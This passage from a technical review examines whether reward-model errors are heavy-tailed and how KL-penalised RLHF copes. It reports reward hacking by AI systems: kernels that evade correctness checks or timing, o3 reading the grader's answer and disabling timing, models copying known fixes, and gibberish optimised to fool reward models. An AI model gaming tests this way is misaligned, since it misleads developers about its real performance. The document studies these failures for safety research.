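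Starling's scores on random tokens are harder to interpret. The histogram has a slight right skew and a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The exponential Q-Q plot, drawn for the upper half of the scores, is consistent with either a light or a heavy tail and has one outlier. That outlier is weak evidence of a heavy tail, because even if those 15,000 scores were exactly exponential, the largest would average 10.2 times their mean and would exceed 12.6 times the mean in one sample out of twenty.

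The Hill plot is near 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuates over the rest. A stable value of 0.20 would mean a power law with exponent 5. A score a thousand times rarer would then be about 4 times as high, and no KL penalty could limit the score. Such a tail should be visible in a sample this large. For a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has the same exponent, the largest of 30,000 draws is typically about ten standard deviations above the mean, compared with four for a normal distribution.

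A normal distribution can also produce a Hill estimate of 0.20. For standard normal scores, the estimate is about 0.21 when it uses the top 5% of the sample, 0.13 with the top 1% and 0.08 with the top 0.1%. The estimate is evidence of a power law only if it levels off as the fraction shrinks, instead of continuing to fall. It also depends on where zero is set. Adding two standard deviations to every score lowers the top-1% estimate from 0.13 to 0.07.

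*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) avoids the problem of the zero point by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. The fitted shape ξ equals 1/α for a power law, is zero for an exponential tail, and is negative when scores have a ceiling. Its standard error is roughly (1 + ξ)/√m for m scores above the threshold. The top 5% of 30,000 scores would give an error of about 0.03, small enough to distinguish a ξ of 0.20 from zero. Kwa and colleagues did not fit this distribution, but judged Starling more likely to be light-tailed for their purposes because Llama is a more reasonable base policy than random tokens.

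### Many answers to one prompt

Later studies drew thousands of answers from the same starting point. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) wanted to use a few samples to forecast the best score, which requires a model of the upper tail. They took partial answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and had the same model complete each one many times. They scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

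For each of two partial answers, the main body of the distribution of 5,000 scores was irregular, but the top 20% closely followed a truncated normal, meaning the upper part of a normal curve. The truncated normal fit had an R² of 0.9957 in one case and 0.9989 in the other, compared with 0.9851 and 0.9707 for a normal curve fitted to all the scores. The distributions for nine more partial answers looked similar by eye.

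These figures favour a normal tail over an exponential one by only a modest margin, because an exact exponential tail would still reach an R² of about 0.98 against the same reference. An answer ten standard deviations above the mean would have pulled the R² below 0.9, so neither sample contained one. Li and colleagues then assume that the density stays exactly normal at every higher score. The 5,000 scores cover the range needed for their search, which uses at most 1,000 samples per problem, but they do not support the assumption much beyond that range.

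Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, sampled 8,192 answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to each of 128 prompts. They published the score distributions for four of these prompts, chosen without looking at the scores. All four distributions are skewed left, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, and depart from a normal curve, particularly in the tails. The most skewed, for a creative-writing prompt, has an excess kurtosis of 1.19, compared with zero for a normal distribution.

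Neither skewness nor kurtosis describes the upper tail by itself. Kurtosis reflects extreme scores on both sides of the mean, and in a pool of 8,192 answers, a single one ten standard deviations from the mean would add about 1.1 to it. The negative skew suggests that the extremes are mostly low scores. The scores come from the gold reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which stands in for true quality, so they are evidence about that model and not about the smaller proxy models that the experiment optimised.

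Two papers on sampling efficiency report score distributions with similar shapes. *BEACON* (2025) describes scores from a Nemotron reward model as roughly normal within a typical prompt, though for some prompts most scores are high and a few are much lower. *AdaBoN* (2025) examined several pairs of language model and reward model and found mostly smooth distributions, sometimes skewed, with a few peaks. Its method estimates each distribution by replacing every observed score with a small normal curve, so the estimated tail above the highest observed score is light by construction.

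Low outliers matter little for the theorems on inflated scores, but they could matter for true quality if they marked rare, disastrous answers.

### Reports of heavy tails

Some papers do report heavy tails, but in a different sense or on a different scale. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated a tail index for each of 500 prompts from 1,024 answers and found a range from light to heavy. They first rescaled scores to lie between 0 and 1, then applied a version of the Hill estimator to the gap between each score and the maximum. Their model is

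P(1 − U ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ)

and they call the tail heavy when κ is large. At κ = 2, a tenth of all answers score within 0.01 of the maximum. At κ = 0.1, which they use as the midpoint between their two regimes, only about one answer in a thousand would reach even half the maximum. "Heavy" here means that many answers crowd near a ceiling. That is close to the opposite of a tail with rare, enormous scores, and the results of Hsu and colleagues are not evidence of the condition in Theorem 1.

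Zhou shows how a change of scale can produce a heavy tail. Four language models each completed 30,000 prompts from a toxicity benchmark, and the Detoxify classifier estimated the probability that each completion was toxic. Estimates of the shape parameter ξ from the top 5% of these probabilities ranged from 0.91 to 1.21. A ξ of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for probabilities because they cannot exceed 1. Zhou then converted the probabilities to log-odds and refitted the top 1%, which gave estimates between −0.18 and 0, indicating light tails.

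Zhou attributes the false reading to the ceiling at 1. The ceiling does explain an estimate of −1.01 for one model at a higher threshold, where many scores are just below 1. But the high readings also arise because most of the probabilities are tiny. A small probability is approximately the exponential of its log-odds, so converting log-odds to probabilities stretches the upper tail, just as exponentiating normal scores makes them log-normal. Reward models trained on comparisons already score on a log-odds scale, since the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that an annotator prefers one answer to the other. The log-odds result is therefore the closer analogue to reward model scores, although a toxicity classifier is not a reward model.

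Two other apparent differences in the same study were artifacts of a small sample and of the choice of threshold. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and a standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. Later, one pair of models appeared to differ at one of five thresholds, but the estimates varied too much between thresholds for this to be evidence of a real difference. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models takes at least 31,400 prompts per model when the threshold is the top 5%, and that detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 125,600.

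Zhang and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues for heavy-tailed behaviour in reward-model scores, but most of the measurements in that paper suggest light tails. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues deliberately created heavy tails by applying a power transformation to the scores or adding Weibull noise.

### Pooling across prompts

Annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores can differ from prompt to prompt. A histogram that combines many prompts mixes these offsets with real differences between answers.

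Pooling can create a heavy tail out of light ones. Suppose that each prompt's scores are normal with mean zero, but that their variance differs between prompts and equals 5 divided by a chi-squared variable with 5 degrees of freedom. The pooled scores then follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail. A policy cannot exploit this tail, because it chooses answers and not prompts. The square-root limit for normal scores applies within each prompt, and averaging it over prompts gives

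average gain ≤ √(2·KL·E[σ²])

where σ² is a prompt's variance, with an average of 5/3 in this example, and KL is the average divergence over prompts. A divergence of 0.15 nats can add at most 0.71 to the mean score. Anyone who applied Theorem 1 to the pooled histogram would wrongly conclude that the gain had no limit.

Pooling scores across prompts can also hide a heavy tail. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and the prompts' averages have a standard deviation of 5, an answer ten within-prompt standard deviations above its own prompt's average can lie less than two pooled standard deviations above the overall mean. It would not stand out in a histogram of all the scores.

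These distortions could affect both the 16,000 Starling scores, which pool many random openings that each act as a prompt, and Zhou's data, which contain one completion per prompt. The data from Li and colleagues have the reverse problem because they divide the answers too finely. A policy chooses how its answer begins, so it can favour openings whose completions have unusually variable scores. Even if the scores for every opening have a normal tail, the distribution over whole answers can be heavy-tailed when the variances differ enough. Li and colleagues' theory excludes this by assuming an upper limit on the variance, but eleven partial answers cannot establish that limit.

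### From light-tailed scores to light-tailed errors

The error X equals U − V, so it can exceed x only if the score exceeds x/2 or quality falls below −x/2. Therefore

P(X > x) ≤ P(U > x/2) + P(V < −x/2)

whether or not error and quality are independent. If scores have a light upper tail and quality has a light lower tail, large positive errors must be light-tailed too. The inference can fail only if quality has a heavy lower tail.

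Kwa and colleagues expect such cases to be unusual, but one arises whenever a reward model gives ordinary scores to rare, disastrous answers. An answer with a true quality of −1,000 and an ordinary score of 0 has an error of +1,000, yet it doesn't stand out in a histogram of scores. Optimising for the score neither particularly favours nor discourages such answers.

On problems with a checkable answer, if quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the error differs from the score by at most 1 and so has the same kind of tail. The AIME measurements are therefore the best evidence for light-tailed errors, within the range they cover. The results of Yano and colleagues for normal scores show that light tails do not guarantee a good outcome.

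For open-ended answers, researchers often estimate the error by subtracting a gold reward model's score from the proxy's. Suppose that both models share an error S, perhaps because both overrate long answers, and that the proxy and the gold model also have errors P and G of their own. The estimate is then

(V + S + P) − (V + S + G) = P − G

Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels any error they share, however heavy its tail. The risk of missing such error is greatest when the proxy is trained on the gold model's judgements, as in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, because it then learns the gold model's mistakes as if they were true preferences. Conversely, a heavy tail in G can make a good proxy look erratic. The two models' scores must also be on a common scale for the difference to be meaningful.

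### How rare an exploit can a sample rule out?

Suppose an exploit would stand out in a plot of scores, and none appears among 16,000 answers. If the exploit's true rate is q, the chance of missing it is (1 − q)^16,000. This equals 5% when q is about 1 in 5,300, so with 95% confidence the sample rules out only higher rates. In general, the limit is about 3/n for n draws with no exploit.

The table applies this limit to the largest single samples, assuming none contained an exploit. The last column shows how often an exploit at the limit would appear in a million draws from the same source.

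| Sample | Scores | Highest rate not ruled out | Expected appearances in a million draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one partial answer | 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 600 |
| Aouad and colleagues, one prompt | 8,192 | 1 in 2,700 | 370 |
| Kwa and colleagues, text from Llama | 16,000 | 1 in 5,300 | 190 |
| Kwa and colleagues, random tokens | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

A training run easily reaches a million draws, since 32 answers to each of the 31,000 prompts that InstructGPT used for reinforcement learning would give about a million. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean draws. The result would hold only for the base policy, because training changes how often the policy produces each answer.

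The implications of this limit depend on the optimisation method. Best-of-64 makes no answer more than 64 times as likely, so it would return an exploit with a base rate of 1 in 5,300 at most 1.2% of the time. The sample is therefore fairly reassuring for best-of-n when n is small. A trained policy could produce the same exploit in 1% of its answers with a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats, and it could produce far rarer exploits as often with only a little more divergence.

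The calculation also assumes that the exploit is recognisable from its score. A bad answer that scores only slightly above the good ones would look like part of a normal tail, even if it appeared in the sample hundreds of times. Finding such answers requires judging their quality separately from the score. Random sampling can find exploits with extreme scores, but it is slow, so Kwa and colleagues also used a gradient-guided search for high-scoring texts.

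## Searches for extreme scores and exploits found during training

An optimiser may reach high-scoring texts that would not appear in any sample of practical size. Researchers have tested this by searching for texts that a reward model overrates. Other evidence comes from exploits found while training or evaluating AI systems on tasks with measurable results.

### A token search on Starling 7B

Kwa and colleagues ran their gradient-guided search on Starling 7B-alpha. The method, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, is a faster version of one designed to find text that gets around a chatbot's safeguards. Over 1,000 rounds, it altered tokens in texts of up to 133 tokens to raise their score. The best text scored 2.2377, and the base policy, Llama 7B-chat, gives it a log-probability of −1,339.70.

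If the text fills all 133 tokens, its negative log-probability under Llama is about 10 nats per token. Choosing each token uniformly at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 would give 10.4 nats per token, so the text is hardly more likely under Llama than a random string.

The paper works out the cost of a policy that produces this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama:

KL ≈ 0.01·(log 0.01 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats

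This figure is right, although the printed formula has a minus sign before 1,339.70. The gain in average score is less certain. The paper's formula subtracts a base average of 0.3329 from 2.2377, which gives a gain of 0.019 at 1% use. The printed result is 0.0257, which comes from adding the two numbers and would be correct if the base average were −0.3329. Either way, the policy gains about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Keeping only the top 1.6 in a million of Llama's outputs has the same KL divergence, and would raise a normally distributed score by 4.9 standard deviations.

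The text gains less than 0.002 points per nat of surprise on the score-per-nat test, so a KL-penalised policy would not favour it unless β were below about 0.002. At β = 0.1, the policy would favour it only if it scored more than about 134 points above ordinary answers.

The search could use any text, however improbable, and still found no very high score, which is evidence against an effectively heavy tail. Even an exponential tail with a mean of 1 point would have reached 1,340 points at a surprise of 1,340 nats.

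The calculation covers one exact text, but an exploit may have many variants, and a policy that used all of them would diverge less. If half of the tokens could be anything without lowering the score, the surprise of the group of variants would be roughly 670 nats, and a policy that produced texts from this group 1% of the time would still diverge by about 6.7 nats. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the text being unique.

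The search maximised only the score, so it could have missed a text that scored slightly lower but that Llama was far more likely to produce. It may also have missed texts with higher scores.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

A stronger search did find extreme scores in newer reward models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to produce meaningless text that a reward model would score highly. They targeted the Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B versions of Skywork-Reward-V2. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2.

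They tried two variants of the attack on each model, with eight outputs for each of 100 prompts. An output succeeded if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text scored | Llama version: mean score | Llama version: success rate | Qwen version: mean score | Qwen version: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
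| Gibberish, first variant | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second variant | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

A person would immediately recognise these texts as nonsense. Random tokens score badly, so the reward models do not simply overrate all unfamiliar text, and sampling random strings would not have revealed the problem.

The high scores do not prove that the score distribution has a heavy tail, even over random strings. For the Llama version, the lowest and highest scores among eight random strings averaged −4.16 and −2.33. If the scores are roughly normal, this spread implies a standard deviation of about 0.64, which puts the second variant's gibberish about 73 standard deviations above the mean. A score that high has a probability of about e^(−2,700) under a normal distribution. But the random strings were 2,048 tokens long, and there are about e^(24,000) possible strings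 of that length, so a vast number of them would be expected to score that high even with a normal tail.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues do not report how improbable the gibberish is under an ordinary base policy, and they trained without a KL penalty, so they did not measure the trade-off between score and divergence. The second variant's texts scored 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers on average. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, RLHF would favor such an exploit if its surprise (negative log-probability under the base policy) were below about 263 nats.

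Plausible estimates could fall on either side of that limit. At 10 nats per token, as in the Starling search, a 2,048-token text would have a surprise of about 20,000 nats and gain only 0.0013 points per nat. But the gibberish is repetitive, and language models predict repetition easily, so most of its tokens might add very little surprise. If only the first 26 tokens added 10 nats each and the rest almost none, the reward gained would roughly equal the penalty at β = 0.1. A Rényi penalty would discourage the exploit further.

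The starting point also differed from ordinary RLHF, because the policies produced meaningless text from the first step. In the second variant against the Llama version, 9 of 800 outputs outscored GPT-5's answers before training. A chat model begins with fluent answers and may never sample anything close to these texts. The experiment shows that optimisation can find extreme scores in leading reward models, but not that a normal training run would.

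### How training creates its own tail

Training in the second variant raised the average score from −18.15 to 43.78. By the end, the lowest-scoring of eight outputs to a prompt averaged 42.78 and the highest-scoring averaged 44.54. The trained policy's scores are therefore clustered narrowly, far above those of good answers, with no long tail leading up to the cluster.

Suppose the base policy's scores are standard normal, except that one output in a million exploits a fault and scores 20. As exponential tilting gets stronger, the ordinary scores rise a little, but the odds of the exploit grow much faster.

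| β | Share of outputs using the exploit | Mean score | What 1,000 outputs would probably show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.0001% | 0 | a normal curve |
| 2.9 | 0.1% | 0.4 | a normal curve and perhaps one extreme outlier |
| 1.42 | 50% | 10 | two separate clusters |
| 1 | 99.7% | 19.9 | a narrow cluster at 20 and a few low scores |

During training, the score distribution becomes a mixture of ordinary answers and exploits that score much higher. In the second row it looks heavy-tailed, although the base policy's scores were normally distributed except for a single rare fault. In the last row the upper tail has disappeared because the exploit is now the typical output. Someone looking at histograms from different stages of one run could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the tail, and none of the histograms would show how rare the exploit was at the start.

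Some measurements fit the mixture picture. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In several settings, the reward gains from training were concentrated on answers that a separate check of their true quality rejected. When the reward depended only on format, it rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes detecting exploits as outliers in the reward model's internal representation of answers. This supports the idea that exploits form a distinct group, but outliers in that representation need not have extreme scores.

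An exploit can also pass from one model to the next. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it scored answers higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained with it learned the habit, and OpenAI then used their outputs to fine-tune new models. If a developer measures KL divergence from a model that already has such a habit, the KL penalty no longer discourages it. In the example above, restarting from the policy in the second row would reduce the exploit's surprise from 13.8 to 7 nats.

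### Rewards without a ceiling: speed and profit

Kwa and colleagues warned that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors even if current reward models don't. Program speed may be one such source. Several groups have used AI to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The groups scored each kernel by its speed-up, the reference program's run time divided by the kernel's.

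This ratio grows without limit as the measured time approaches zero. If a tiny share of programs have measured times spread evenly down to zero, the chance of a speed-up above x falls only in proportion to 1/x, which is a power law with exponent 1 and an infinite mean. A real computation always takes some time, so the far end of this tail would consist of timing errors and exploits.

In February 2025, outside analysts could not verify a claim by Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, that its "AI CUDA Engineer" made programs 10 to 100 times as fast. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports that the company then admitted the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

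The company's researchers later measured how much such loopholes could distort results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), they ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard test. The average speed-up was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 after they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some invalid programs passed every check with apparent speed-ups of 50 to 120. One false speed-up of 120 would add about 0.6 to an average over 200 tasks.

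Sakana's system improved programs by evolutionary search and left the language models' weights unchanged. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes the same kind of failure in reinforcement learning. KernelBench timed only the main queue of work on the graphics processor, and the model learned to move work to other queues. Of its 250 programs, 82 used this trick, and the overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. After the researchers fixed this and other faults, the mean speed-up was 3.12, the median 1.42 and the maximum 120. The maximum alone contributes about 0.5 to the mean. Because these speed-ups come from different tasks, they do not show the tail on any one task, and scores pooled across prompts have the same limitation.

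The training algorithm, GRPO, already limits the effect of an extreme reward. It normalises the rewards of several answers to the same prompt by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In a group of eight, a single extreme answer gets a normalised reward of about 2.6, whether its speed-up is thousandfold or millionfold. The other seven get about −0.4 each, so differences in quality between them hardly affect the update. An exploit can therefore stop the policy from learning anything useful from that prompt.

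CUDA-L1 also clips the normalised reward at 1.5, which weakens the push towards the exploit but does not restore the differences between the other answers. The paper justifies this value by saying that a speed-up of 1.5 is already significant, but the limit applies after normalisation, so it is measured in standard deviations, not speed-up.

*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses the logarithm of the speed-up in its reward and caps it at the value for a 16-fold speed-up. The logarithm turns the 1/x tail into a light, exponential one.

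METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found even more extreme values with OpenAI's o3 model. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which o3 was supposed to write a fast kernel. The program o3 wrote instead found and returned the correct answer that the grader had already computed, and disabled the step needed to measure the time properly, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. The score came from an evaluation and did not train the model, but METR takes the behaviour as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat in training.

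Profit has no obvious upper limit either. In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) built a simulated clothing shop in which an AI agent earns most of its score from growth in the shop's assets. Before they fixed the simulator, refunding an unsettled sale created cash the agent could spend. They report no absurd totals from this fault. The final score limits the profit term to between 0 and 1, but the environment also provides an uncapped version for training, where such a fault could matter more.

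Exploits of unbounded rewards do not always produce extreme values. *Kevin* (2025) reports that a model trained to write fast kernels sometimes copied the reference program and collected the reward for a correct answer with a speed-up of 1.0. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5% of submissions, as exploits. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was to compute at lower precision than the task required, which can give a believable speed-up. Another 134 cases involved overriding the timing functions. A search for outliers would be more likely to catch the timing overrides than the use of lower precision.

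### Pass/fail rewards

Many coding tasks give a reward of 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. This reward is bounded, so it cannot have a heavy tail, but AI systems still exploit it. *EvilGenie* (2025), which introduced a set of programming tasks designed to reveal such exploits, found cheating by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Rogero cites a 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a software repair test. The audit judged that the model retrieved a known fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successful solutions. Agents could also exploit the bounded parts of StoreBench's score. Originally, an agent could earn full marks for continuity by quitting after 5 of 60 periods.

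With a pass/fail reward, exponential tilting multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), so the ratio of cheating to honest solutions never changes. If 10% of the base policy's answers solve the problem honestly and one in a million passes by cheating, cheating accounts for about one passing answer in 100,000 at every β. If the reward is instead speed-up, which is unbounded, and the honest solution scores 2 while the exploit scores 100, exploits outnumber honest solutions by about 3,250 to 1 at β = 5.

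A pass/fail reward gives successful cheating the same reward as an honest solution, but it does not protect against cheating when honest solutions are rare. If 0.1% of answers pass by cheating and 0.01% pass honestly, cheating accounts for 91% of passing answers. This may partly explain why, in the evidence Rogero reviews, models that do not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheat on harder versions.

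In this calculation, the honest success rate also rises, from 0.01% to as much as 9%, so the policy still gets better at that problem. The greater danger is that a model that learns to cheat on hard problems will also cheat on easier ones it could have solved honestly. How readily this happens seems to depend on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but found it harder than expected to elicit cheating through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize cheating from one problem to another. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily in the researchers' supervised fine-tuning experiments.

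Cheating on a pass/fail test is harder to detect because it earns the same score as an honest solution. METR found o3's exploits on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, by inspecting runs with unusually high scores. That method did not work on HCAST, a set of software tasks where scores cannot exceed 1, so METR had another model read the transcripts. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. RE-Bench's uncapped scores may not explain the difference, since o3 could see the full scoring function on RE-Bench and the tasks may have been harder. METR warns that both methods probably missed cases.

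Capping a reward can remove the same warning sign, but developers can preserve it by recording the original value while training on the capped one. CUDA-L1 did something similar, rerunning a program on a second graphics processor whenever the program's measured speed-up exceeded 3 or was more than twice the previous record.

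## Human disagreement and labelling errors as a source of heavy tails

Speed-ups and profits can be extreme because nothing limits them. A reward model's scores, by contrast, come from people's choices between answers, so their size depends on how often people agree and on the formula that converts agreement into numbers. Labelling mistakes mostly make the fitted scores less extreme. Disagreement can still cause very large errors, because a choice between two answers does not record how much either one helps or harms the person choosing.

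### From agreement to score differences

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability p that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b is

p = σ(U(a) − U(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Solving for the difference gives

U(a) − U(b) = log(p/(1 − p))

which is the log-odds of the preference. Agreement of 75% corresponds to a difference of 1.1 points, 90% to 2.2, 99% to 4.6 and 99.99% to 9.2. Developers fit the scores by minimising the average *logistic loss*, ℓ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)), where the *margin* m is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

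If everyone prefers response a to response b, no finite reward difference is large enough to fit that preference under the Bradley-Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then never produces b, however strong the KL penalty. Small samples make unanimous labels more common. If 80% of people prefer a, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. Learned rewards stay finite in practice because developers regularise reward models and the models underfit the labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, loses this regularising effect.

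Ordinary datasets contain little information about large reward differences. If four labels are unanimous, true agreement could still be as low as 47% at 95% confidence, and if ten are unanimous, it could be as low as 74%. Showing that agreement exceeds 99% takes about 300 unanimous labels. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which people prefer a to b 99% of the time and c to b 98% of the time. One trained model might learn 99.99% for the first pair and another 98.01%, each within about one percentage point of the data. If both learn 98% for the second pair, the first model implies that people prefer a to c 99.5% of the time, and the second implies a roughly even split.

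### What random label flips do

Suppose that annotators pick the wrong answer 5% of the time, however large the gap in quality. In the long run, no pair can then show more than 95% agreement, so the fitted reward difference is at most log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes a form of carelessness that has this effect, in which annotators label each pair carefully with a fixed probability and otherwise toss a coin. Tossing a coin for 10% of the pairs produces 5% errors.

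The limit of 2.9 applies to a pair on its own. Suppose everyone ranks a above b above c, and annotators compare all three pairs equally often, with 5% of labels flipped. The scores cannot differ by 2.9 in every pair, because the difference between a and c is the sum of the differences between a and b and between b and c. The best fit puts neighbouring answers 2.3 points apart, and a and c 4.6 apart. Longer rankings allow a wider range of scores, but the flips still keep it finite.

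Flipped labels do not limit the scores of text unlike anything the annotators compared. Suppose a reward model has learned to add 0.01 points per word from pairs whose lengths differ by at most 200 words. Length then accounts for at most 2 points of the difference in score within any training pair, but an answer 10,000 words longer than another gains 100 points. Label noise can therefore lighten the tail of the scores on training pairs without affecting the tail that an optimiser will reach.

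Mistakes may instead become rarer as the gap in quality grows, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes in its simulations. This kind of noise doesn't limit scores and only changes their scale. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in quality, so annotators who were right about a pair 90% of the time would be right 75% of the time. The shape of the tail stays the same, but a KL penalty with the same β becomes twice as strict relative to the scores.

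Some methods try to undo the flips. Robust DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, assumes a known flip rate ε and replaces the loss with

[(1 − ε)·ℓ(m) − ε·ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. Because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, it simplifies to ℓ(m) − ε·m/(1 − 2ε), which falls without limit as the margin m grows. The correction therefore removes the cap that the flips had imposed on the margin. On pairs with a single label, training can reduce the loss indefinitely by making the scores more extreme, unless something else limits them.

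Tests of robustness to bad labels have mostly been encouraging. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reversed between 5% and 30% of the training labels, and its label-correcting method beat the alternatives at every rate. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), systematic shifts in the training labels left average accuracy on RewardBench between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 without noise. Aouad and colleagues added Bradley–Terry noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and their scaling curves kept the same square-root-logarithmic shape with a slightly looser fit. However, accuracy and win rates depend on how a model ranks ordinary answers, so they give little information about the size of extreme scores.

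### When losses are heavy-tailed

When a label contradicts a large score gap, the loss is about the size of the gap. Heavy-tailed losses therefore require heavy-tailed gaps, but such gaps alone do not guarantee heavy-tailed losses.

If the model's probabilities are correct, losses are always light-tailed. The loss exceeds x only when the annotator makes a choice to which the model gave a probability below exp(−x), and such choices then occur with that same small probability. So for any x above log 2,

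P(loss > x) ≤ exp(−x)

whatever the distribution of scores. A heavy tail in the losses means that labels contradict large gaps more often than the model predicts. For example, suppose that on new pairs the gaps follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 3 and annotators flip 5% of labels. About six pairs in a million then have a loss above 20. With correct probabilities, at most two in a billion would.

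Scoring existing pairs with a different reward model can reveal such contradictions. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) did this for several public datasets. In TuluDPO, ORPO and UltraFeedback, the score gaps spread widely in favour of the chosen response, which adds almost nothing to the loss. The reward model also ranked some pairs opposite to their labels, particularly where GPT-4 had supplied the ratings or the dataset relied on simple averages. Either the label or the reward model could be wrong in those cases.

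An extreme loss also affects training less than its size suggests. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the margin is −1/(1 + exp(m)), whose size never exceeds 1, so a label that contradicts a gap of 100 points pushes the scores barely more than one that contradicts a gap of 5. The derivative of squared error on numerical ratings, however, is twice the error, so a single rating of 1,000 among 99 ratings of zero moves the fitted score from 0 to 10. On the usual scale of 1 to 5, no rating can be that far from the rest.

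Even if each label can push the model only a limited amount, a corrupted one can do a lot of damage where data are scarce. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a corrupted label has a large influence when it concerns a feature that the other comparisons barely cover. If only one pair in the dataset contains a certain kind of formatting, its label determines whether the model learns to reward that formatting. The paper's method gives such comparisons less weight.

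### The assumed noise determines the tail

The logistic curve follows from a particular assumption about human judgement. Suppose an annotator perceives an answer's quality as W = U + ξ, where ξ is random noise, and picks the answer with the larger W. If ξ follows a Gumbel distribution, then exp(−W) is exponentially distributed with rate exp(U). The smaller of two independent exponential variables is the first one with probability equal to its share of the total rate, so

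P(a preferred to b) = exp(U(a)) / (exp(U(a)) + exp(U(b)))

which is the Bradley–Terry formula. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) sets out this derivation. Normal noise leads instead to the probit model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Statisticians have also tried heavy-tailed noise. *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis* (2020) uses Student-t noise and describes a 2009 model by Abbas and Aslam that uses Cauchy noise, a power law with exponent 1.

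The next table gives the score difference each model assigns to the same level of agreement, scaled so that 75% agreement corresponds to a difference of 1 in every column.

| Agreement | Normal noise | Gumbel noise (Bradley–Terry) | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 32 |
| 99.99% | 5.5 | 8.4 | 3,200 |

Under Cauchy noise, even a much better answer loses fairly often, so only an enormous difference in quality can explain nearly unanimous votes. The same votes can therefore produce modest scores or a very long tail, depending on the assumed noise distribution, which developers rarely test.

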